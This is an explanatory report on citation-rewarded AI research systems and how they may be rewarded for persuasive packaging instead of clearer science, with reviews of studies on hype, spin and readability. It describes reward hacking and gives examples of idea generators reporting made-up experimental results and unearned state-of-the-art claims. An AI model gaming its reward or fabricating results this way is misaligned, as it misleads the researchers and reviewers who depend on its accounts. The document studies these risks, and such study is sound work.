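# Telling clearer writing from persuasive packaging in AI-written research

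## AI systems rewarded for citations, and what the reward can see

AI research systems use large language models to propose ideas, write and run experiments, and draft papers. Developers can train such a system by scoring its output and adjusting the system toward whatever scores well. Some recent projects base the score on citations, because citation counts are public, plentiful and widely used to measure scientific influence. A paper's citations depend on what its authors found, but they may also depend on how the authors wrote it up. A system rewarded for citations, or for a good review, could therefore gain by improving either. Some changes to the writing help readers understand a result, while others make the result seem stronger than it is. The two are hard to tell apart because both can make a paper more pleasant to read.

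### Reinforcement learning, proxy and target

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The two citation-trained idea generators described below both use a version of one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes several answers, and the algorithm compares the reward r_i of each answer with the rewards of its whole group:

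A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. Apart from limits on how much the model may change, the algorithm uses only the rewards. If one research proposal scores well because the idea is good and another because its title is catchy, training reinforces both.

The designers of these systems want something like research that advances a field, which is the target, but they reward a proxy, such as a citation count, a predicted citation count or a review score. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the target, or harms it. In *APRES*, a Meta study of automatic paper revision, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list several things besides quality that affect citations: how many researchers work on a topic, when a paper appears, and how much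 it is promoted on social media. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and expect both human authors and AI systems to game citation counts.

A paper's substance is what the researchers did and found, including their methods, their experiments and all their results, even the failures. Its presentation is everything about how they tell it, including the wording, order, emphasis, title, figures and omissions. Omissions belong to presentation because leaving a failed experiment out of a paper does not change what the researchers did or found. The failure is still in the experimental record, which consists of the project's full logs, code and results. An untested proposal has no such record, and its substance is just the proposal.

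### Citations received, citations predicted, and review scores

Actual citations are the most direct signal but the least practical, because a training run needs rewards within seconds or minutes. To reward a model with actual citations, someone would have to carry out each idea, publish it and wait for years. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) collected citation counts in March 2026 but used only papers published up to December 2024, because newer papers have had little time to be cited, whatever their merit.

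Developers can avoid waiting for citations to accumulate by rewarding predicted citations instead. They train a judge model, an AI model whose scores or comparisons serve as the reward, on old papers whose citation counts have had time to accumulate. The judge can then score new text immediately. The generator's reward is therefore a prediction of citations, based on whatever text the judge receives.

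Review scores, from human referees or from a judge model imitating them, also arrive much sooner than citations, but they are a poor substitute for them. Zhao and colleagues gathered 26,707 submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and tried to predict each paper's "influential" citations, a count that filters out passing mentions. Predictions from the human reviewers' scores missed by about 5.0 citations on average, compared with 5.3 when guessing the same average number for every paper. A system trained to please reviewers might therefore learn rather different habits from one trained to attract citations.

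### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs of papers

The fullest worked example of a citation-based reward comes from a group centred on Fudan University in Shanghai. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They then define the impact of a paper p as the citations it can expect over all future years:

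I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t. This closes the gap between proxy and target by definition, since the better paper simply is the one with more citations to come. The authors do concede, in their limitations, that citations are an imperfect form of feedback.

Tong and colleagues drew their training data from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024. Raw citation counts would mostly favor old papers in busy fields, so they paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the more cited paper's count. That left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

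The judge receives two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The 1,000 main test pairs also have wider citation gaps than the training pairs, at least 32 citations and at least half of the larger count, so the accuracies below are for fairly clear-cut cases. The two judges have 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (4B and 30B), the adjustable numbers inside a model.

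| Test | 4B judge, before → after training | 30B judge, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main citation test | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Biology preprints | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

On the main test, the 30B judge scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, which scored 81.6%. Something in titles and abstracts clearly predicts citations, and the judge learned to detect it. The result on review scores seems to conflict with the finding that reviewers' scores barely predict citations, but the ICLR test is easy because it uses only the top and bottom tenth of submissions by rating, with a median gap within a pair of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge could separate those papers and still be of little use for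 telling apart the ones in the middle.

### An idea generator rewarded by its win rate

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, which proposes ideas. The generator receives the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times. The judge compares every proposal with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and the reward for a proposal is the share of its seven matches that it wins:

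r_i = (number of wins) / 7

A proposal that beats five of its rivals receives a reward of about 0.71. The generator trained on about 32,000 proposals from 4,000 seed papers. The reward came from the 4B judge, which had 77.3% accuracy on the main test, rather than the more accurate 30B judge.

The researchers compared each trained generator with its untrained version on 200 further seed papers. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which of the two proposals would get more citations. The trained 30B generator won 81.5% of its comparisons and the 4B generator 76.5%. The evaluators answered the same question, in the same words, that the judge had answered during training. The 81.5% win rate is therefore good evidence that the generator learned to win this kind of comparison, but much weaker evidence that its proposals would get more citations, and weaker still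 that they would lead to better science.

The researchers also trained the generator with the plain 4B model as judge, before that model had any citation training. The resulting 30B generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so the gain was 23 points with the untrained judge, compared with 31.5 with the citation-trained one. Most of the measured gain was therefore available from a language model's ordinary preferences about abstracts. Those preferences may track good ideas, good packaging, or both, and the win rates can't distinguish between these possibilities.

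The generator proposes ideas, and the reward is a judge's guess about how such text would fare as a paper. None of this involves citations to the generator's own work. Tong and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, and they name this as a limitation.

### Citation labels with the results removed

Kale and colleagues, at TCS Research in India, argue that this design, which trains a judge on pairs of abstracts, makes the judge sensitive to "surface cues", such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of a topic. Paired abstracts usually address different problems, so the judge may learn to recognize fashionable problems instead of good solutions.

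Their alternative starts from about 100,000 computer science papers. They divide each paper's citations by its age in years and sort the papers into five classes, from almost no citations per year up to 40 or more. A language model then reduces each full paper to two paragraphs, one stating the research goal and one describing the idea. Its instructions are to leave out results, benchmark scores, comparisons with earlier work and claims of superiority. This removes much of the presentation, including most self-praise, and puts every paper into roughly the same prose.

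A reward model learns to predict the citation class from the two paragraphs. It picks the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for guessing among the five classes. It is within one class 90.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy still comes from the topic. In a side experiment, a simple statistical model reached 34.5% using only the words of the research goal, and only 36.2% when it also used the words of the proposed solution.

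A generator writes an idea for a given goal and receives the predicted class, from 0 to 5, as its reward. All the ideas in a group address the same goal, so a fashionable topic cannot earn one idea a higher reward than another. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper on that goal. By majority vote, they judged 30.66% of the base model's ideas impactful, and 51.66% after reinforcement learning. All three rated the trained generator best, but GPT-4.1 approved 81.80% of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.90%. As in the Fudan study, no one tested the ideas.

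The extraction step also cleaned only the papers in the training set, so the reward model scores the generator's own wording unedited. The generator's prompt forbids words such as "novel", "outperforms" and "state-of-the-art". Even so, one sample printed in the paper, a proposal for detecting fake faces in face-recognition systems, claims "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although no experiments were run. The evaluators still rated the idea impactful. A single sample does not show how common such claims are, and because the reward model was trained on text without them, it is unclear whether this one raised the reward.

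### What the reward depends on

The reward depends only on what the judge is given. In the Fudan design, that is a title and an abstract, the most carefully polished part of a paper. When the judge compares real papers, it also gets their dates. It gets no methods section, tables, code or logs, so it cannot check whether an abstract reports all the experiments or only those with good results.

Tong and colleagues tested some other explanations for their judge's success. One control set contains 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer science professor, quarter of the year and subfield, so that the judge cannot rely on a famous name or institution. Another contains 245 pairs matched closely on topic. Training still improved the Qwen3 judges (the 4B and 30B models above) by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a control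 for writing style, such as giving the judge the same abstract in two wordings to see whether its answer changed. Matching on a professor might hold some writing habits constant, but the professor often did not write the abstract.

The appendices hint that wording matters. In one example the 30B judge correctly favours a paper on a new training algorithm, and one of its stated reasons is the abstract's own praise of the algorithm as "stable, efficient, and performant". This is suggestive at most, because a model's written reasoning is not a dependable guide to what determined its answer. In another example the generator, asked to follow up a paper on how language models learn to reason, proposes a method called UG-VR and reports that it broadened the range of correct solutions in mathematics, code and science, though it had run no experiments. The untrained version also reported made-up results,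 so training did not create the habit, and the instruction to write as if for "a typical academic paper" invites it. But nothing in the reward discouraged it. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the UG-VR proposal partly because it was "better-branded", according to the authors' summary of the vote. The other two evaluators gave more substantive reasons, mainly that researchers could adopt the method without retraining a model from scratch.

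Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TIGER* that a generator may collect high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims of experiments that never took place. Their system learns individual researchers' taste from ratings, not citations, but it pairs a generator with a reward model in much the same way as the citation-based systems. As a precaution, they have a separate model restate each idea in neutral language, and they score the restatement. The citation-based systems have no such step.

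Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that presentation affects a citation-based score, because their system changes presentation on purpose. It first searches for a list of scoring criteria that predicts citations over a paper's first twelve months. A second model then edits a finished paper, over up to 120 rounds, to raise its score on those criteria. This editing process searches over drafts and does not use reinforcement learning. The editing model is instructed to leave the results alone, and the software blocks changes to tables. Scores still rose, and with one of the two editing models they rose twice as much for papers near the acceptance borderline as for clear accepts (3.33 points against 1.67). Readers with machine-learning training, who did not know which version was revised, preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs.

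If the edits changed only what they were meant to, a score built to predict citations can rise a lot without any change in the science. The authors say they cannot guarantee that every edit left the content intact, and no one has yet counted citations to the revised papers. One innocent explanation for the result is that the originals were hard to follow and the revisions are not. Preference votes can't settle this, because a reader may prefer a paper for being clearer or for sounding more impressive.

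### One experiment, three versions

In an invented example, an AI agent tests a new method on five datasets, and the method helps on three but not on the other two. The agent's logs contain all five results, and it could use them to write any of three papers.

Version U is accurate but hard to understand. Its abstract reads, "Positive differentials in the principal metric obtain for a three-element subset of the five corpora under consideration, the complement exhibiting none." A patient reader can work out that the main metric rose on three of the five corpora and didn't rise on the other two.

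Version C is accurate and clear: "The method improved accuracy on three of five datasets and did not help on the other two."

Version P reports only the successes: "The method consistently improves accuracy, as we show on three datasets." All three results are true, and the sentence is as easy to read as version C's.

All three versions have the same substance because the same agent ran the same five tests. Version C conveys the same facts as version U but takes less effort to read. Version P leads the reader to believe that the method works wherever anyone has tried it. A judge model that receives only titles and abstracts could tell from version C that the method failed on two datasets, but version P would give it no sign that those datasets exist.

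## What counts as a gain in clarity

A change of presentation is a gain in clarity if it lets readers reach a more accurate view of the substance, or the same view with less effort. Researchers could check for one by giving each version of the invented example to a separate group, asking how many datasets the agent tested and how many the method helped on, and timing the answers. Readers of version C would give the right answers faster than readers of version U, so version C is clearer. Readers of version P would also answer quickly, but they would say "three" to both questions, so version P is not a clarity gain over version U.

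The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also defines plain language by what "intended readers" can easily do with a text, in a definition that the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard* reproduces. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists four principles: readers get what they need, find it easily, understand it easily and use it easily. ISO's *Plain language* (2026), the part of the standard on science writing, covers texts for readers of mixed backgrounds. It does not explicitly address papers that specialists write for one another, though it notes that experts from other fields may prefer plain language.

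The intended readers matter because an edit can help one group and hurt another. Replacing a technical term with an everyday phrase may help a journalist but give a specialist less precise information. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects, describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood AI-generated summaries less accurately than the original texts. This was probably because the summaries left out details those readers could have used.

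### What clearer writing adds to research

Clear writing makes research more useful even though it leaves the experiments unchanged. More people, including those outside the subfield, can apply a result if they can understand it. Other researchers can repeat an experiment if the paper lists the exact data, settings and steps. Readers can also find mistakes more easily.

Suppose a paper describes its tuning with the sentence "Final configurations reflect favorable evaluation characteristics." A clearer version would be "We tried 40 settings and kept the one that scored highest on the test data." A reviewer reading the clearer version would probably catch an error that is easy to miss in the original. Test data should show how a method performs on new cases, so choosing the settings by their test scores makes the method look better than it is.

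The clearer version would then deservedly get a lower score. A gain in clarity therefore does not depend on readers liking the paper more afterwards. Clarity will often raise approval of strong work, because readers who understand it will think well of it, but it may lower approval of weak work. Rewarding a system only for approval would therefore encourage it to leave the tuning sentence obscure.

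A little evidence suggests that clearer writing can lower ratings. *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) describes a 1980 experiment in which J. Scott Armstrong varied the writing in the conclusions of four management papers. Experts rated the better-written versions less favorably. Obscure prose may have impressed them, or the clear prose may have shown them how little the conclusions contained. The result is weak evidence either way, because the experiment used only four papers and altered one section in each. The more recent experiments on writing and comprehension described below also don't show whether clearer writing helps readers find errors, because none of them planted a mistake in a paper to test this.

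### Readability scores, polish and complexity

Measuring what readers understand takes time, so researchers often use readability formulas instead. Feld and colleagues used a common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula uses only sentence length and word length. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains that word length is a rough stand-in for difficult vocabulary, and sentence length for difficult grammar. The creators of such formulas chose the coefficients to fit reading-comprehension data from native English speakers.

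Version C has 17 words and 25 syllables in one sentence, which gives a grade of 8.4. Version U's grade is about 18. This ranking matches common sense. But if the agent changed "did not help on the other two" to "did as well on the other two", the sentence would become false and its grade would still be 8.4, because the word and syllable counts would stay the same. Putting the 17 words in random order would not change the grade either.

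*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports two criticisms of applying these scores to scientific papers: long words and sentences can be appropriate there, and surface features such as syllable counts do not adequately capture how easy a text is to read. A statistician reads "heteroscedasticity" faster than a paraphrase of it, but the single word gets a worse score.

A polished text is fluent, free of mistakes and professional in tone. Correcting a wrong preposition adds polish and can change what a reader thinks of the work, but it often makes no difference to what the reader understands. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, cites an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues in which people rated the same scientific content lower when it was written in non-native-like rather than native-like English. The evidence was preliminary and covered only abstracts.

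An AI model that polishes a paper may also change its content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI editing and co-writing significantly changed the content and meaning of people's essays. Someone who asks a model for a language edit can't assume that the paper still makes the same claims.

### Complex prose in human and AI-assisted papers

Two large studies have measured how scientific prose changed once AI writing tools became common. Both measure it mainly with a readability score.

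In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers shared publicly, often before peer review. Researchers posted these preprints between January 2018 and June 2024 in three repositories: one mainly for mathematics, physics and computer science, one for biology, and one for social science, law and the humanities.

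The researchers had no record of who had used AI, so they inferred it from word patterns. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, when few people had AI writing tools. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. They classed a later manuscript as AI-assisted if the words in its abstract were similar enough to those in the rewritten set.

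They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is related to the grade-level formula but gives easier text a higher score, and reversed its sign so that higher meant more complex. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Publication is a form of approval, since it depends on what reviewers and editors thought.

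AI-assisted manuscripts were more complex on average in all three repositories. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. The same reversal appeared when the researchers used the amount of promotional language, syllables per word, or a grammatical measure. It also appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where they used reviewers' scores instead of publication as the outcome.

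In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, complex AI-assisted papers did badly with reviewers. Reviewers seem to have noticed the weak research, at least on average, though a hurried reader might not. The data therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Complexity may also partly measure how much of a manuscript the AI wrote, since AI-assisted text is more complex in general.

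The researchers say that they cannot establish cause and effect, because people chose for themselves whether to use AI and the method misses authors who edited AI text thoroughly. Light polishing is especially hard to detect. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tried four other detection tools on abstracts that AI had only polished. The tools classed 77% to 99% of the abstracts polished by ChatGPT or DeepSeek as human, much as they classed the originals. The "human" group in a study of this kind could therefore contain many AI-polished papers, so it is better to read the study as comparing light or no use of AI with heavier use.

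The second study, *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), has better information about what happened to each manuscript. It covers *Organization Science*, a management journal whose AI task force had access to all its submissions. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to score 6,957 initial submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, mostly using the abstracts.

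Submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Reading ease had been fairly stable since 2013 and then fell sharply. In January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021, a large shift, since a standard deviation is a typical distance between one submission and the average. Heavily AI-written submissions accounted for nearly all of the decline. The journal's decisions also varied with the AI score, as these figures for submissions since ChatGPT's release show:

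| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Mean reading ease (standard deviations) | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Manuscripts with an AI score of 15–30% had lower reading-ease scores than the mostly human ones, yet editors treated them at least as well. Across all submissions, a manuscript one standard deviation more readable was only two to three percentage points less likely to be rejected without review. So the reading-ease score captured little of what editors disliked about the heavily AI-written manuscripts.

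The writing also may not have become less clear by the definition used here. Gartenberg and colleagues did not test readers, and they acknowledge that nearly everyone who reviewed their article questioned whether they were measuring writing quality. AI-written abstracts had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but they also had more specifics, less passive voice and less hedging. Less hedging might reflect directness or, as the researchers note, overconfidence.

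The two studies' results also differ for human writing. Among the preprints without signs of AI, those with harder prose tended to be more successful, while at *Organization Science*, where most submissions were mainly human-written, those with easier prose had a slight advantage. Readability scores are not consistently related even to approval, and they would be a poor reward for a system meant to write clearly.

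### When good prose costs almost nothing

Kusumegi and colleagues explain their result with an argument about signals, which are visible things that carry information about hidden ones. A reviewer cannot watch a team run its experiments but can see how well the team writes. Writing well used to take time and skill, and teams that took care over their prose may also have taken care over their research. So good prose was weak evidence of good research, even for a reviewer who did not care about style. Kusumegi and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy.

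Some invented numbers show how the evidence disappears. Suppose half of all papers come from careful teams. Careful teams write polished papers 80% of the time and careless teams 20% of the time. The chance that a polished paper comes from a careful team is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If every team has an AI model that polishes prose for almost nothing, and careful and careless teams both write polished papers 95% of the time, the same calculation gives a 50% chance that a polished paper came from a careful team. The reviewer would have guessed the same without looking at the prose.

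A reviewer who keeps the old habit still assumes that a polished paper has an 80% chance of coming from a careful team. If a careless team has an AI model improve its paper without changing any claims or hiding any failures, this reviewer's estimate of the chance that the team is careful rises from 20% to 80%, even though the team is as careless as before. If the edit also made the paper easier to understand, it was a clarity gain. For this reviewer it was also persuasive packaging, because it raised the reviewer's opinion beyond what the experimental record supports. The team did nothing dishonest, and the error comes from the reviewer's use of a rule of thumb that no longer works.

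Some evidence suggests that writing now takes less effort. In the preprint data, authors who began using AI then posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the repository. The largest increases, up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English had probably taken the most effort. This also suggests that judging research by its prose was unfair. Awkward English often reflected an author's first language rather than the quality of the experiments, so reviewers who stop relying on prose may judge some papers more accurately. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely on the authors' reputation and institution instead.

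The signalling argument does not fully explain the reversal in the publication data. If polish had simply become uninformative, complex prose would have no relationship with success among AI-assisted papers, but the relationship is negative. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more heavily. When they compared papers by the same author, heavier AI use no longer had a statistically significant relationship with rejection. The difference could therefore come mostly from who uses AI and for which papers.

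The same problem can affect a judge model. Tong and colleagues trained theirs on papers posted through 2024, many of them written before AI writing tools were common. If the carefully written papers tended to get more citations, the judge could have learned to favor careful prose. A generator trained against that judge can write careful prose for any idea, good or bad.

### Experiments that measured approval

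Unlike publication data, an experiment can separate the effect of writing from everything else about a paper, if people judge the same research in two wordings. Feld and colleagues collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the new version kept the original meaning. Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists then each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one. No one saw both versions of the same paper.

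The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written. The 30 economists, who did not know about the editing, rated the overall quality of the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher, or about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also estimated that they would be 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, and that it would be 4.1 points more likely to be published in a good journal. Only six of the economists guessed that the study was about writing. The benefit seemed larger for papers that had been poorly written, although for overall quality the difference could easily be due to chance.

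The editing lowered the introductions' grade level on a readability formula only slightly, from 15.3 to 14.7. The editors were trying to make the papers easier to understand, and the ratings went up. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that complex writing goes with scientific merit, although Kusumegi and colleagues cite it in support.

Feld and colleagues measured approval and did not test understanding. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. The edited versions may have helped them find a contribution they would otherwise have missed, which would make their higher ratings more accurate, or they may have taken good prose as a sign of a competent author. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it had no independent measure of how good each paper was. The editing guideline also told the editors to remove hedging, except where readers might otherwise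 get a claim wrong. This is harmless for phrases like "I would argue", but deleting a word like "fairly" can make a claim stronger. The students' check on the meaning makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which researchers edited an abstract, written by either a person or a model, for a hypothetical conference. Expert reviewers then judged the edited abstracts without knowing their origin, which made no difference to their decisions. Researchers who did not know where their abstract came from made fewer changes to the AI-generated ones, often because they found them more readable. Errors could get through this way if a fluent draft looks finished to the person checking it, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone understood the research better or worse.

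Readers' approval can change even when the text does not. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers with machine-learning expertise to judge abstracts written by people and by AI models. The readers struggled to tell which was which, but their beliefs about AI involvement strongly affected their evaluations. *AI in Writing*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry that runs until April 2027, holds the research content constant and varies only how the authors write it up. Its main outcomes include social media engagement and an index of academic quality, so it should give better evidence about how readers receive the writing than about how well they understand it.

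### Experiments that measured understanding

The largest comprehension experiment found a gain that meets both parts of the definition of a clarity gain. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or AI-simplified texts. The 31 texts covered subjects such as biomedical research, law and finance, and the simplifying model was designed to lose as little information as possible. Readers of the simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more multiple-choice questions correctly and rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. When participants could not look back at the text, both groups did worse, but the gap of about four points remained.

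Smaller experiments with better-written or simpler texts have had similar results. Feld and colleagues describe one by Freeling and colleagues, in which undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better, and were more confident in their understanding, after the researchers had improved the writing. David Markowitz compared GPT-4's short summaries of scientific papers with summaries by the papers' authors. PsyPost reports that 250 participants answered a question about each summary they read and then described the findings in their own words. They understood the AI versions better.

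Markowitz's results also show how understanding and approval can rise together. He reports in Stuff (2024) that the simpler summaries improved people's view of the scientists, even though the scientists and their research were the same in both conditions. A reader who understands a finding better has some reason to think well of the person who found it, but a system rewarded for that good opinion could learn easier ways to produce it.

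Ratings can also miss a loss of understanding. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts, with one summary by a human writer and six by an AI model for each abstract. The AI summaries had better readability scores. The 150 participants rated them about as simple, coherent and faithful as the human ones, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. A reward based on readability would have favored the AI summaries, and one based on ratings would have scored both kinds about equally.

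Guo and colleagues found that individual summaries that participants rated as more faithful or coherent tended to produce slightly better answers. Automated measures were worse predictors of comprehension than these ratings. Of the ten that the researchers tested, only one was reliable, and it checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the content.

The results are less contradictory than they look, because each study compared AI text with a different kind of writing. The simplification experiment used difficult originals, and Markowitz used researchers' summaries of their own work. Guo and colleagues used text that people had written specifically for a lay audience, which is harder to improve on.

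*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also used expert-written lay summaries as the comparison, and there readers understood the AI-written summaries better. The 50 participants first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary that the model had tailored to those questions. However, every participant did the two parts in the same order, and the chat itself may have taught them some of the answers, so the wording of the summaries might explain only part of the gain. Chan and colleagues also found that personalization could add made-up content and reinforce a reader's existing biases.

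A comprehension test can detect only the differences that its questions cover. If someone asked readers only whether the method in the invented example improved accuracy on three datasets, version P would do as well as version C. Questions about negative results would separate them. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which uses reader learning to train a model that writes science news, gives examples in which the trained model kept negative findings that an ordinary model had left out or stated vaguely. Those findings were in the abstracts the model worked from, but version P omits the two failures in the invented example, so someone writing questions from version P alone would not know to ask about them.

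## Hype, overclaiming and selective framing

Version P of the invented paper makes the method look better than it is by leaving out two failures. An author could also report all five results and oversell them by praising the method or drawing too broad a conclusion. These practices often occur together, but a reader needs different evidence to catch each one.

Hype is promotional wording that praises the work without adding information. Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the reported evidence supports. Selective framing means choosing or ordering true statements so that readers draw a conclusion the full record does not support. An author could distort the accurate sentence in version C in any of these ways:

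| Practice | Rewritten sentence | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | "Our groundbreaking method improved accuracy on three of five datasets and did not help on the other two." | The sentence itself |
| Overclaiming | "The method improves accuracy on any dataset." | The results in the paper |
| Selective framing | "The method improved accuracy on three datasets." | The experimental record, if the paper omits the failures |

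"Groundbreaking" is obviously praise, and deleting it loses no facts. The overclaim looks like an ordinary conclusion until the reader sees two failures in the results table. The selectively framed sentence is literally true, but it omits the failures. A careful reader can find them if the paper mentions them in an appendix; otherwise, only someone with the agent's logs can. Version P combines selective framing with a mild overclaim, because "consistently" is a lot to conclude from three datasets.

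Hype is not always persuasive packaging, because readers might ignore a word like "groundbreaking" and think no better of the work.

Many of the experiments on readers come from medicine, where researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results show. Spin can involve any of the practices in the table. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* found at least one kind of spin in 107 of 128 abstracts. The most common kind was causal language, which appeared in 53% of the abstracts and is a form of overclaiming when the study design cannot establish a cause. One abstract stated that a drug "increases" oxygen pressure in the brain, based on a before-and-after study of seven patients. Hype appeared in 26% of the abstracts and selective reporting in 12%. The last figure may be too low, because missing results are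 hard to count from published articles alone.

Readers can occasionally check an article's framing against an outside record. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a research review, describes a study by Roest and colleagues that compared articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of the same trials. Of 16 trials without a positive result, three had articles containing spin, and the agency had judged all three trials questionable or negative.

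### When "novel" is hype and when it is information

The simplest way to find hype would be to search for words such as "groundbreaking" and "novel", but some of these words also have informative uses. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, wrote rules for telling the two apart. They chose 11 adjectives that authors use to stress novelty and drew 50 sentences containing each from the abstracts of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Three annotators then applied six steps:

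1. If the adjective expresses no positive judgment, it is not hype. "In the first aim" only numbers the aims, whereas "our study will be the first to" makes a favorable claim and goes on to the next steps.
2. If the adjective is an exaggeration, such as "revolutionary" or "unparalleled", it is hype.
3. If deleting the adjective would leave the content of the sentence unchanged, it is hype. If the deletion would change the content, or the sentence gives a reason for the adjective, it is not.
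4. If a modifier strengthens the adjective, as in "truly novel", it is hype.
5. If the adjective stands beside another promotional one, as in "innovative and creative leader", it is hype.
6. If the case is still unclear, the annotators consider whether the whole sentence sounds promotional.

The third step tests whether a word adds information, which can depend on the sentence. "Novel" is redundant in "discovered a novel gene", since nobody discovers a gene that is already known. But it is informative when a project "uses a novel approach" to treat a disease, because without it readers would learn only that the project uses an approach. Similarly, "innovative" is hype in "we developed innovative technologies" but not in a sentence that calls a study innovative because no previous research has examined its question.

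The annotators judged "groundbreaking" to be hype in all 50 sentences and "innovative" in 41 of 50, but "first" in only 17 of 50 and "novel" in 18 of 49. They initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences, then resolved all but 13 through discussion and discarded those. A fourth person, who relied on intuition without having seen the rules, agreed with the final labels for 82% of a set of test sentences. That was not much better than labeling every sentence as hype, which would have been right 73% of the time. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on their labels, reached 86%.

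The rules do not check whether a claim is true. A false claim that no previous research exists can pass the third step, while calling a method revolutionary fails the second even if the method really did change its field. Batalo and colleagues acknowledge that penicillin was revolutionary, but point out that nobody can know this about a method until its effects are visible. They also suggest that even a deserved "revolutionary" can be promotional, because it tells readers what to think instead of letting them judge the research themselves. They treat exaggerated certainty, such as changing "might cause" to "causes", as a separate matter, and in this report it counts as overclaiming. Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues made the guidelines and labeled sentences public with the later conference version (2026).

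### Promotional words and citations

Two large studies of promotional wording use a cruder method, counting words from a list of 139 that linguists compiled from NIH grants. The list includes all 11 novelty adjectives above, so every "novel" and "first" counts as promotion, even where it is informative. It also includes "significant", "effective", "strong" and "largest", which authors with strong results have more reason to use. PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle* questions several other entries, such as "reproducible", "systematic" and "interdisciplinary".

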